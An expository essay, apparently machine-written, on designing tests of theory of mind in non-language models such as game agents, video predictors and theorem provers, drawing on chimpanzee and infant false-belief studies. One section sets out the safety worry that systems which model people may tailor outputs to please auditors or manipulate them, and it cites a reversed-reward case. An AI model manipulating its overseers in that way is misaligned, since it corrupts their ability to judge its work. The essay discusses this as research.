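# Testing social knowledge in models that lack a natural-language interface

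## Models without a language channel, and what counts as social knowledge

Researchers usually test what a chatbot knows about people by giving it a short story, such as one about two colleagues and a misplaced key, and asking a question about it. Many AI systems cannot be tested this way because they do not use language. A chess network takes a board position and returns a move, and a weather model takes pressure readings and predicts later ones. Such systems may still have learned something about people in training, because people produced their data or designed their problems. To test for this, researchers need a question that they can pose through a system's inputs and that the system can answer through its outputs.

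Social knowledge here means what a model has learned about agents with minds, human behavior, or human culture. A model knows a social fact if its outputs depend on that fact in the right way, regardless of what else happens inside the model.

### What goes in and what comes out

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the standard example of a game agent that learns only from games against itself (self-play). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its interface in full. For chess, the network receives 119 grids of eight by eight squares. Most mark where each type of piece stood in the last eight positions, and a few carry castling rights, move counters and the player's colour. The network returns a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, with illegal moves set to zero,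 and a value, which estimates the result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). A search then explores continuations and produces a second set of move probabilities from how often it visited each move. A tester therefore has to choose a readout, meaning the output to take as the model's answer. It could be the network's initial move probabilities, the value or the move after search, and these may differ.

A theorem prover works in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a prover modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaProof takes in the current proof state, which consists of the hypotheses so far and the goals still open. It returns a list of tactics, which are short commands that advance the proof by a step, and an estimate of how many steps remain on the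 longest branch. Lean runs the tactics. An attempt ends in a proof, a disproof or a timeout, and any of these can serve as the readout.

Video predictors are harder to interpret. Meta's V-JEPA takes 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels with parts hidden and predicts a latent representation of the hidden parts, which is a list of numbers that a second network computes from them. *PriVi* (2025) describes this method and applies it to footage of primates. Training needs no captions. The prediction can't be viewed as a picture, so the natural readout is the size of its error. That error is in the model's own units, because the second network is a running average of the first one's past weights, so a tester cannot compare raw errors between two models. Trajectory predictors are simpler. They take the positions of some pedestrians over a few seconds and predict their next positions.

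Scientific models take measurements as input and return either a forecast or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the input for other programs. A tester can compare a forecast with what happened. To test an embedding, the tester has to fit a small extra model to predict some fact from it.

### Checking that the language channel is really absent

A model whose interface contains no English may still have been trained on a great deal of it. Theorem provers are the clearest example. Kripner and Straka (*NanoProof*, 2026) point out that developers made the stronger open-weight provers by fine-tuning large language models. Kripner and Straka trained their own small prover from scratch, but they began with 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of text on mathematics and code. AlphaProof was trained on about 300 billion tokens of similar material before it was given any proof states.

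The tester should first type some English into the model. If it replies in sensible English, the tester can question it directly. If not, the tester should find out what weights the developers started from and what data they used, since a model may no longer answer in sentences but still retain much of what it learned from them.

The label "language model" is a poor guide to a model's exposure to human data. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) calls the network inside its prover, Minimo, a language model because it has the architecture of one. But Minimo starts from random weights and the axioms of a single field, such as arithmetic or group theory. It makes up its own conjectures and learns from trying to prove them, so its training includes no human-written theorems. Minimo is a useful control because its exposure to human data is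 known and it shows what a negative result looks like.

A model trained without language may still have been exposed to people. V-JEPA trains without text, but its training videos, which *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) lists as HowTo100M, Kinetics and Something-Something, show people giving demonstrations, doing sports and handling objects. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that V-JEPA's successor trained on over a million hours of video. Such a model has had ample opportunity to learn from video alone how people move and what they tend to do next.

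### Why anyone wants the test

The main practical reason comes from AI safety. Much safety research tries to make AI systems learn what people want, from their approval or behaviour. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argued that researchers should put more effort into powerful systems that work without such a model of humans.

Kumar and Garrabrant's central example is a system that designs a transit network for a new city. Engineers run it on made-up city data, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting metrics. If the system has no model of the engineers, a design that looks good to them probably is good, because the system could not have aimed to please them. If it does model them, the design may appeal to them partly because it was fitted to their judgement, and their audit is no longer independent of the system. Kumar and Garrabrant compare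 this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a higher score reveals less about how well the student knows the subject.

A bug in a system that represents human preferences can also cause harm that depends on those preferences. The essay's toy example is a flipped sign in the objective. OpenAI reported a small real case from fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change reversed the reward, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters were told to rate lowest.

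Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that modelling humans is close to manipulating them, because a good psychological model helps a system infer what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. One commenter called this magical thinking, arguing that a police analyst who fits a regression to predict which crimes get solved is nowhere near building a master criminal. This objection seems right about a regression, but it is less reassuring about a system that can plan.

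The more serious reply in the comments is that avoiding human models means accepting a much less useful system. Each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviours an AI system could have, and a useful system needs a great many bits to arrive at the behaviour its users had in mind. A system that holds all those bits and interprets them correctly already understands people well, so it has an implicit human model whether or not anyone set out to build one. Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded part of this in the essay, where they note that even abstract puzzles carry information about their designers. Another participant answered that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, which does not require a system to be free of every human trace.

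Both sides leave a measurement problem. If developers reduce human modelling, as a further commenter suggested, what remains may be mostly implicit and hard to find. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a long conversation in which Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, proposed treating human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10. Shah expected a system's place on the scale to depend mostly on its task, and gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of good science without human modelling. Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of effort researchers might learn to distinguish a model reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing legitimate reasoning about people from attempts to manipulate them. If he is right, researchers should test whether a system models people at all. His argument favours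 systems such as physics engines and puzzle solvers, which researchers cannot question in natural language.

### Three things a model might know

"Does it model humans?" runs together questions that need different tests.

A model might track what another agent sees or believes. In a card game, for instance, it might bluff only when its opponent has not seen the card that would expose the bluff. This skill is not specific to humans, and an agent that had only played other programs could learn it. Chess offers little opportunity to learn it, since both players always see the whole board.

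Other regularities are specific to humans. A model might predict that a tired club player will miss a bishop's long retreat, though a computer would find it at once. The manipulation argument is about this kind of knowledge, and a model can have it as a bare statistical pattern, without representing what the player believes. Video models have some knowledge of human routine. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2 reached a recall-at-5 of 39.7 on Epic-Kitchens-100, a benchmark that tests whether models can anticipate the next action in kitchen footage. This means, roughly, that the right action was among its five best guesses two times in five.

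Facts of human culture are those that could have been different, such as which chess openings people favour. They are harder to test than they look. Silver and colleagues took the 12 most common human openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and found that AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, discovered all of them and played each one frequently at some stage of its training. People favour those openings partly because they are good, so a program that looks for good moves finds them too. A culture test therefore needs a convention that a model would not discover just by becoming good at the task.

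### The Sally-Anne story

The classic test for beliefs is a puppet play that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

Sally will look for the marble in the basket, because she did not see Anne move it to the box. A child who answers "the box" reports where the marble is and ignores what Sally has reason to think. In the study, 23 of the 27 typically developing children answered correctly; most children under four do not. Psychologists call this a false-belief task because the character's belief differs from reality, and the right prediction follows the belief. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, the correct answer would be the box, and a child could give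 it without thinking about Sally.

The ability being tested is theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and predicting their behaviour from them. Passing a test for it does not quite establish that a model has it. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation that produces those answers. They use the example of the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches its own head. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, so that it passes the test without recognising itself.

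The Sally-Anne test has the same kind of shortcut. The rule "people go back to where they last put things" gives the right answer without mentioning belief. Predicting others' actions this way, from visible cues and past regularities, is called behaviour reading, and every false-belief test has to rule it out.

Versions of the Sally story are all over the internet, so a language model may pass because it has met the answer before. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which models that solved the standard version failed after small changes to it. A model without language, such as AlphaZero, cannot have read the story. But it also has no output that stands for a belief, so the tester must work back from the actions it predicts or chooses, as psychologists do with infants and apes.

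### Log loss

Many of these systems return probabilities, and log loss is the usual way to score them. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to what actually happened:

log loss = −log₂ p, in bits.

If a model gives probability 1/2 to the move a person then plays, its loss is 1 bit. If it gives probability 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, because 1/8 is three halvings. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the move and infinite if it gave the move probability zero, so testers often set a small minimum probability for every legal move. They then average the loss over many moves. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2 give 5 bits over three moves, or about 1.67 bits per move. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 32 legal moves gives a loss of 5 bits per move.

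Log loss captures differences that a count of correct guesses misses. Two models may both favour the wrong move, though one gives the move actually played a probability of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.01. Both score zero on a count, but the first has a log loss of 1.7 bits and the second 6.6.

AlphaZero's training objective contains a term of this form, −**π**ᵀ log **p**, where **p** is the network's move probabilities and **π** is the probabilities its own search produced. To measure how well the network predicts people, a tester replaces **π** with recorded human moves. Most software uses natural logarithms, and dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits. The same measure works for text, where arithmetic coding can compress a file to almost exactly the model's total log loss in bits. It does not work for V-JEPA, which assigns no probabilities to its predictions, so the tester gets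 only a distance between two lists of numbers.

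## Turning a question about minds into a task without words

Chimpanzees and babies cannot answer the Sally-Anne question in words either, so psychologists set up situations where something they already do, such as fetching food or looking at a screen, reveals the answer. These experiments, and the long argument over what the results mean, are the best guide to testing a model without language.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

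In the 1990s, chimpanzees did badly on tests of whether they understood what others can see. Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let them beg for food from one of two people. The chimpanzees avoided a person whose back was turned, but begged as often from a person with a bucket over his head as from one who could see them.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, suggest that the task was at fault. Chimpanzees compete with their groupmates for food and may not understand a human who helpfully offers it. Hare and his colleagues had therefore designed a contest between two chimpanzees, reported in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room that held two pieces of food. Both could see one piece, but a small barrier hid the other from the dominant. Dominants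 took whatever food they could see. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the visible one, even when they had to choose before the experimenters released the dominant.

The 2001 experiments shifted the test from what a rival can see now to what it saw earlier. An experimenter placed a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth barriers while the subordinate watched. The dominant either watched too or sat behind a closed door. In a "misinformed" condition, the dominant saw the fruit go behind one barrier but missed its later move to the other. In the matching control, it saw the move too. The experimenters then shut the dominant's door in every condition and kept it shut until the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage. The subordinate therefore saw the same two barriers, piece of fruit and closed door each time it chose, and the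 conditions differed only in what had happened earlier.

Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with four trials per condition. They got more food when the rival had not seen the food being hidden, and also when it had not seen the food being moved. In each comparison, eight animals scored differently between conditions, all in the predicted direction. The subordinates' scores did not change across the four sessions, which counts against learning during the test.

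Hare and colleagues also considered whether subordinates held back because they were afraid of a dominant that had stared at the food. But in the misinformed condition the dominant had also watched food being hidden, and subordinates still went for the food. In another experiment, the team replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not. Subordinates adjusted at once, so they were tracking which individual had seen what.

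These results support the claim that chimpanzees track what a rival has seen, but they do not show that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. An animal could pass every condition by noting only whether its rival saw where the fruit was finally placed.

In the last experiment, subordinates showed no preference between two hidden pieces of food, although the dominant had seen only one of them in its current place. Hare and colleagues attribute this failure to the changed nature of the competition. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, later found that the space in which the animals compete largely determines whether they show the skill. This explanation may well be right, but researchers who blame the task for every failure and credit the animal with every success can never be proved wrong, so a tester should decide in advance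 what a failure would mean.

### An infant test with four histories

*Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) used a method called violation of expectation. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so researchers show them matched expected and unexpected events and compare looking times.

The infants watched an actor hide a toy watermelon slice in a green box, which stood opposite a yellow one, and then reach into the green box twice more. The toy or a box then moved, and the actor saw all, some or none of the movement. Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes and paused while the experimenters timed how long the infant looked. Each of the 56 infants saw one version of these events and one final reach, with seven infants in each of the eight combinations.

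Onishi and Baillargeon chose the four histories so that simple rules would predict different reaches:

| Rule for predicting the reach | Actor sees yellow box move and return; toy stays in green | Actor sees toy move to yellow | Actor misses toy's move to yellow | Actor sees toy move to yellow, misses its return to green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the toy is | green | yellow | yellow | green |
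| Where she searched before | green | green | green | green |
| Where she last paid attention | yellow | yellow | green | yellow |
| Where she last saw the toy disappear | green | yellow | green | yellow |
| Where she believes the toy is | green | yellow | green | yellow |

In all four histories, the infants looked reliably longer when the actor reached into the box that did not match her belief. A result this strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. This pattern excludes the first three rules in the table, because each makes at least one wrong prediction.

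The bottom two rows are identical, so an infant who had only learned that people look for things where they last saw them disappear would behave like one who understood belief. Onishi and Baillargeon acknowledge this but prefer the belief account, partly because they assume that children are born with a system for interpreting others' behaviour, and partly because their later experiments suggested that infants can predict where an actor will search even when the actor never saw the toy disappear and had to infer its location from clues.

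### Apes watching a film

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tested bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans on the same question. They used anticipatory looking, in which an eye tracker records where a viewer looks just before an actor acts. The 41 apes sat in front of a monitor, and most of them sipped diluted juice, which kept their heads fairly still.

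In the first film, a person in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks, and the man strikes that haystack with a stick. The test follows two such scenes. In one version, the man watches King Kong hide in one haystack and move to the other, then goes indoors, and King Kong runs away. In the other version, the man is already indoors when King Kong moves to the second haystack and then runs away. The man then returns and walks down the middle between the haystacks. Because King Kong has gone, apes that looked for his real location would favour neither haystack. Apes that always looked at his last hiding place would correctly predict where the man expects to find him only in the first version.

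Thirty apes looked at a haystack as the man approached, and 20 of them looked first at the one where he should have expected King Kong to be. If apes were equally likely to look at either haystack first, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in ten. The result was clearer for a second film, about a stone hidden under boxes, at 17 out of 22. When Krupenye and colleagues repeated the first film with the same apes, 19 looked first at the expected haystack and 12 at the other. The repeat is not statistically significant by itself, but the combined result is.

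The team also checked whether the man's movements gave away the answer. They showed 12 adults only the final approach or reach and asked which side he would choose. The adults were right 47.9% of the time for the haystacks and 56.2% for the boxes. Neither rate was reliably different from guessing.

### Findings that did not hold up

The apes' looking test came from a 2007 study of two-year-olds by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)*, Hernik, Kampis and colleagues (2022) repeated it with 160 children, using the original films and with two of the original researchers on the team. Only about half the children looked to the correct side when the actor had a false belief, and only about half did so in the easy scenes, where they could predict the action without considering beliefs. Because the films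 did not reliably get children to anticipate the actor's actions, the false-belief result does not show whether two-year-olds understand belief.

Other laboratories have had similar trouble, including with adults. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to reproduce four published infant findings as groundwork for a larger project, then published the attempts themselves. Other methods have still produced positive results. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that toddlers judge characters by their intentions even when a false belief prevents the intended outcome.

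ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of many laboratories, responded by starting with an easier question, about knowledge and ignorance rather than false belief. Its researchers planned to show toddlers and adults animated scenes of one character chasing another, and to test whether viewers look differently depending on whether the chaser saw where the other character went. A looking test that cannot detect whether toddlers make this distinction would be of little use for studying false beliefs. The researchers also piloted the animations to make sure that viewers would anticipate the chase.

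### The behaviour-reading objection

Even if every one of these results had replicated perfectly, an objection would remain. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls it the logical problem, and Povinelli pressed it for years with his colleague Jennifer Vonk.

A chimpanzee can observe only cues that its rival has seen the food, such as an open door and a head turned towards the barrier. A mindreader infers a mental state from the cue ("she saw it") and uses that to predict what the rival will do ("she will take it"), while a behaviour reader makes the prediction directly from the cue. An experimenter can change what the rival has seen only by changing something observable, such as whether the door is open. Both kinds of chimpanzee then get the same new cue and make the same new prediction, so more trials or better controls of the usual kind will not distinguish them.

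The objection applies at least as strongly to models. A game agent receives the positions of walls and players, and a network can learn directly from rewards that food behind a wall is safe.

### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that a behaviour reader needs too many rules. Andrew Whiten argued in the 1990s that a single internal variable, such as "knows where the food is", can link many cues to many actions. Suppose an animal recognises four ways a rival can learn where food is and five things the rival may then do. It needs 20 rules to link each cue directly to each action, but only nine links if four connect the cues to the variable and five connect the variable to the actions. An animal that learns a new cue and immediately makes all five predictions probably has such a variable.

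This is why varying the tests matters more than repeating them. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) responded to Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman's criticism that researchers credit four-year-olds with understanding false belief only because the children show it in many different situations. Earlier work had concentrated on false beliefs about an object's location, so Scott and Baillargeon tested whether 18-month-olds could attribute a false belief about its identity. Variety cannot settle the matter completely, because Povinelli could answer that the variable in the middle stands for something behavioural, such as "has faced the food", and involves no idea of a mind.

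Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, complain that behaviour rules are ad hoc, because critics invent a new one for each experiment and rarely have evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. This objection is fair for chimpanzees but much weaker for a network that has played millions of games and has probably met every regularity many times. However, a tester can train a copy of the network without the relevant experiences and see whether it still develops the ability, which no one can do with an ape.

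The most direct reply is a goggles experiment that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed in 1998. The subject tries on two pairs that look different from outside, one opaque and one see-through, and can find out which is which only by wearing them. It then meets others wearing the goggles. It has never seen anyone wear either pair before, so it has no rule about how wearers act. If it treats a wearer of the opaque pair as unable to see, it must have drawn on its own experience.

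Senju, Southgate and colleagues ran a version with 18-month-olds in 2011. Some infants wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore a trick one that looked the same but let them see. Both groups then watched a toy being removed in front of a blindfolded actor. Only infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked to where an actor who had not seen the removal would expect the toy. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues ran a similar test with apes, using a barrier that looked solid from a distance. The apes expected an actor behind it to miss an object being moved only if they had found the barrier opaque, rather than see-through, up close.

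These experiments rule out the explanation that subjects learned a rule by watching how others behave around a particular object. Lurz argues that behaviour reading could still explain the results. An ape might learn from its own experience that the barrier blocks the straight line between an eye and an object, and apply that to the actor without any concept of seeing. He proposed using objects that look different from what they are, so that two actors have the same line of sight to an object but different beliefs about it. Both experiments also rely on anticipatory looking, which has proved unreliable elsewhere.

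The goggles experiments seem to rule out explanations based on narrow rules, but not one based on a sufficiently abstract rule. This matters less to someone testing a model than to a philosopher. A rule general enough to cover doors, walls, blindfolds and new barriers lets a system exploit what others have not seen, whether or not it has a concept of belief. A tester should therefore claim that a model tracks what others have seen, list the situations where it does, and leave open what computation produces the behaviour.

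### Designing the test

The tester begins by writing the claim in a form that a result could contradict, such as "The model predicts that a person who missed an object being moved will look in the old place" rather than "The model has theory of mind." It helps to also list the simplest rules that would give the same answer, as in the table of reaches above, because the test items have to distinguish the claim from as many of those rules as possible.

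The tester next lists what the model can take in and put out. A test of this claim needs another agent, an object that changes place, something that blocks the agent's view, and an outcome that depends on where the agent looks. If the model's input can't represent one of these, the tester can't run the test on that model. An attempt to test AlphaZero for false beliefs would fail at this step because both players in chess can see the whole board.

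The tester then commits to one readout before seeing any results. Krupenye and colleagues had two sensible measures, the side an ape looked at first and the time it spent looking at each side. For the haystack film, the first looks leaned towards the belief account, but the viewing times showed no reliable difference. A tester who chooses between such measures afterwards gets two chances at a positive result. The test also has to elicit the behaviour that the readout measures. When the team swapped the roles of King Kong and the man, 28 of the 41 apes looked at neither haystack, probably because they were staring at King Kong.

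The core of the test is a set of matched pairs, meaning two items that differ only in the social fact under test. In one item the actor misses the move, and in the other the actor sees it. If the model returns a probability, the tester subtracts:

effect = p(old place | move unseen) − p(old place | move seen).

Suppose a model assigns the old place a probability of 0.80 when the actor missed the move and 0.30 when the actor saw it, for an effect of 0.50. Another model assigns 0.80 and 0.78, for an effect of 0.02. The second model mostly predicts that people go back to old places, but a test that used only false-belief items would give both models the same score. If the actor does go to the old place, the first model's log loss rises from 0.32 bits when the move was unseen to 1.74 bits when it was seen.

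It is hard to make two items differ only in the social fact, because something visible has to block the actor's view. If a door is shut in one item and open in the other, the model may be responding to shut doors. A good remedy is to shut the door for the same length of time in both items, during the move in one and just after it in the other, so that only the timing determines what the actor saw. The tester should also swap left and right across items, and check for leaks as Krupenye and colleagues did with their 12 adults. For a model, this can mean training a small classifier on the final frames alone. If the classifier can tell the two versions apart, those frames contain a cue that they should not.

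The model must also be able to do the parts of the task that don't involve minds. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, describe how the Sally-Anne test checks this in children. The experimenter asks where Sally will look, but also where the toy is now and where it was at first. A child who gets the questions about the toy wrong has lost track of it, so the answer about Sally is little evidence of whether the child understands her belief. A tester can likewise check that a model keeps track of an object behind a barrier and correctly predicts what an actor who saw everything will do. Hu and colleagues warn that harder, deliberately tricky items can turn a test of social reasoning into a test of general reasoning. If a model fails the simple checks, the tester should report that the test was uninformative.

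Finally, the tester holds some conditions out of training and uses them only in the test. Hare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees came to prefer asking a person who had seen where the food was, but only over scores of trials with feedback after each one. They may have learned only which person led them to food. A network can learn this way too, and faster. Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, note that food competition is easy to set up for artificial agents because it has a clear goal to optimise, but this also makes it easy to train a shortcut. If walls blocked the view in training, the test should use doors or darkness, with the model's weights frozen so that it cannot learn from the test. Replacing one dominant chimpanzee with another was a held-out condition of this kind, and the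 subordinates passed it without practice.

### One question in three systems

Take the question "does it know that someone who did not see the move will look in the old place?"

In a grid game, a rival sees a reward on one square and then walks behind a wall. The reward moves to a new square either while the rival is behind the wall or after it comes back. The model controls a player who benefits from staying out of the rival's way. The test is whether the player avoids the old square when the rival missed the move and the new square when the rival saw it.

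A tester can show a video predictor two films in which a person puts a cup in one of two cupboards and someone else moves it to the other. The person sees the move in only one film, but both films end with the same reach into the first cupboard. If the model uses what the person saw, its prediction error at the reach should be larger in the film where the person saw the move.

To test a theorem prover, the tester writes the story as formal statements about who observed what, then checks whether the prover can prove "she looks in the old place" or its negation. If the tester includes an axiom that people who miss a change keep their old belief, a proof shows only that the prover can apply an axiom. If the tester leaves the axiom out, neither statement follows, so a sound prover can't prove either one, no matter how much its network has learned about people.

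## Testing whether a game agent tracks what others see and believe

Game agents are the easiest of these systems to test for social knowledge, because a game can contain a rival, something the rival is after, and ways to block its view. Some researchers train an agent to compete with a rival and then examine how the agent plays. Others train a network to watch agents and predict what they will do next.

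### The chimpanzee contest as a grid game

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) turns the chimpanzees' contest over food into a computer game. A subordinate agent starts at the left edge of a small grid. The program places a dominant agent and one piece of food on random squares in a five-by-five area, with the dominant agent facing north, south, east or west. Only the subordinate can move. The dominant agent has a 180-degree field of view, so it sees the food unless the food is behind it.

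The subordinate learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. It gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant cannot see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see. It also loses 0.1 points at each time step. A round ends when the subordinate eats or after 100 steps.

The network receives the game as grids of zeros and ones that mark where things are, along with the direction the dominant is facing. It also has a memory, because the subordinate can lose sight of things as it turns. Labash and colleagues compared two ways of encoding positions. An allocentric input works like a map with north always at the top, while an egocentric input shows everything relative to the agent and shifts whenever the agent turns. Moves can also be allocentric ("north") or egocentric ("forward"), and the team trained agents with each of the four combinations for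 20 million steps.

Only the agent with egocentric vision and egocentric moves learned the game well. Across all possible starting arrangements, it ate the food in 93.38% of cases where the dominant could not see it and in 0.7% of cases where the dominant could, a difference of 92.7 percentage points. The other agents' main mistake was leaving food they could safely have eaten.

The allocentric agents failed even though their input contained enough information to tell what the dominant could see. Labash and colleagues also trained networks to classify whether the dominant could see the food, with no walking involved. The allocentric version was more than 90% accurate after four passes through the data, while the egocentric version reached only about 83% after twenty. The allocentric agents seem to have had trouble turning the answer into movement. An agent with egocentric vision and moves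 can walk forward when food is ahead, but an agent with a map must also take account of which way it is facing. A tester who sees an agent fail should therefore check whether it can fetch food when no rival is present.

### What the agent could have learned instead

In this game, the right action depends only on how the food's position compares with the direction the dominant faces. If the dominant faces north, food to the south of it is safe, and similar rules cover the other three directions. The behaviour-reading objection, in its simplest form, is that an agent that learned these four rules would behave in exactly the same way if the dominant were a lamp and the rewards penalised eating in the light.

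The test also used only starting arrangements that the agents had seen in training. Labash and colleagues acknowledge that their agents practised for thousands of rounds, whereas the chimpanzees needed no training on the task. Psychologists call working out what someone else can see "level 1" perspective taking. The team proposed the term "level 0" for agents that show the same behaviour only after extensive training.

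In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gets the right answers without the intended ability. In *Mind the Gap*, a later review of the wider field, several members of the same team concluded that shortcuts could explain many of the reported successes in training networks to have a theory of mind, because the tasks had been too narrow (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022). They encouraged researchers to use complex, open-ended environments. This would make it harder for one simple rule to succeed everywhere, but also harder to build two situations that differ only in what a rival saw. A sensible compromise is to train the agent in a varied world and test it in a small, controlled one.

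Testers can also look for shortcuts before they run a test. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes an audit for written theory-of-mind questions. It uses an advanced language model to find rules that give the right answers without reasoning about minds, and a statistical score to find words that predict the answers. The language models found about 80% of the simple shortcuts. For a grid game, the tester can replace words with features such as the distance between the rival and the food, and measure how well each feature predicts the correct action. In Labash and colleagues' game, the feature "the food is behind the dominant" would predict the correct action perfectly.

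### A two-by-two test

Labash and colleagues varied only whether the dominant could see the food. A stronger test also varies whether the food moves.

Suppose the agent and a stronger rival have both seen food in box A. The program lifts the food out and either moves it to box B or puts it back in A. In every round, a screen blocks the rival's view for the same length of time, either while this happens or just afterwards. The tester then records how often the agent approaches the box that now contains the food. Approaching it is safe only if the food moved to box B while the screen was up, because the rival will then go to box A.

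The table gives invented approach rates for three agents. One tracks what the rival saw. The other two follow crude rules. One of these approaches whenever the screen was up while the program handled the food, and the other approaches whenever the food moved.

| Situation | Tracks what the rival saw | Approaches after a blocked view | Approaches after a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food put back, rival watching | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
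| Food put back, view blocked | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Food moved, rival watching | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Food moved, view blocked | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Interaction | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents approach 80% of the time in the false-belief case, so that case cannot distinguish them. The evidence comes from the interaction, which measures how much more a blocked view matters when there was a move to miss:

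interaction = [p(approach | moved, blocked) − p(approach | moved, watching)] − [p(approach | put back, blocked) − p(approach | put back, watching)]

This is (0.80 − 0.20) − (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.55 for the agent that tracks what the rival saw, and zero for the other two.

An agent that combines the crude rules can still produce a misleading result. Suppose a blocked view and a move each multiply the odds of approaching by seven. If the agent approaches 5% of the time with neither, it approaches 27% of the time with either one and 72% with both. The interaction is (0.72 − 0.27) − (0.27 − 0.05) = 0.23, although the agent has not tracked what anyone sees or believes. The tester can guard against this by repeating the calculation with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of rates. The crude rules combined then give an interaction of zero, while the agent in the first column still has a large one, about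 2.3.

Even a genuine interaction does not show that the agent attributes a false belief to the rival. As with the chimpanzees, the agent may register only that the rival missed the food's last move, without predicting where the rival will go. To test for that prediction, the program could remove the food while the rival's view is blocked and put equal, smaller pieces in box A and a new box C. An agent that expects the rival to return to A should choose C, while one that registers only that the rival missed a change has no reason to prefer either box.

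The interaction may not be specific to minds either. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solves written false-belief problems. They found that one group of the model's internal components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. The same mechanism contributes to solving problems about false photographs, in which a camera photographs an object that then moves. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs.

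A tester can run a similar control in a grid game by replacing the rival with a machine that drives to the last location it received by radio. If blocking the signal has the same effect on the agent as blocking the rival's view, the agent probably tracks out-of-date records in general, and the tester should not describe the ability as specific to minds.

### New conditions after training

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger version of the food contest to test whether networks can handle conditions missing from their training. The game has five boxes, a large treat and a small one. The player and an opponent watch the treats go into boxes and sometimes move between them, while a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent then heads for the best treat it has seen. It is closer to the boxes than the player, so it wins if both choose the same box.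 The opponent may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about the location of each treat, giving nine combinations. The full set contains 47,040 different trials.

The networks in this study received the sequence of events and picked a box, rather than playing the game. They had learned from examples labelled with the correct answer, and were at least 97% accurate on the kinds of trial they had trained on. Michelson and colleagues then trained networks on all the trials without an opponent and, of the rest, only those in which the opponent knew where both treats were. These networks did poorly when the opponent had missed something. The team concluded that the network "tends to learn shallow mechanical patterns".

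This result is weaker evidence against the agent than it seems, because every opponent in training knew where both treats were. The rule "if there is an opponent, take the smaller treat" was therefore always right, and the agent had no need to learn a rule about what the opponent had seen. A chimpanzee, by contrast, has lived for years with rivals that sometimes miss things. A fairer test would include some poorly informed opponents in training and hold out others for testing.

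Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda followed up with *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, which added training trials in which the opponent had never seen the large treat, or had seen neither treat, and held out all false-belief trials. They also divided the problem into steps, such as locating the treats, working out when the opponent's view is blocked, and predicting which box it will choose. Together, hand-written rules for each step solved every trial, while random choice gets 20% right. They then replaced one rule at a time with a small network to see which steps it could learn.

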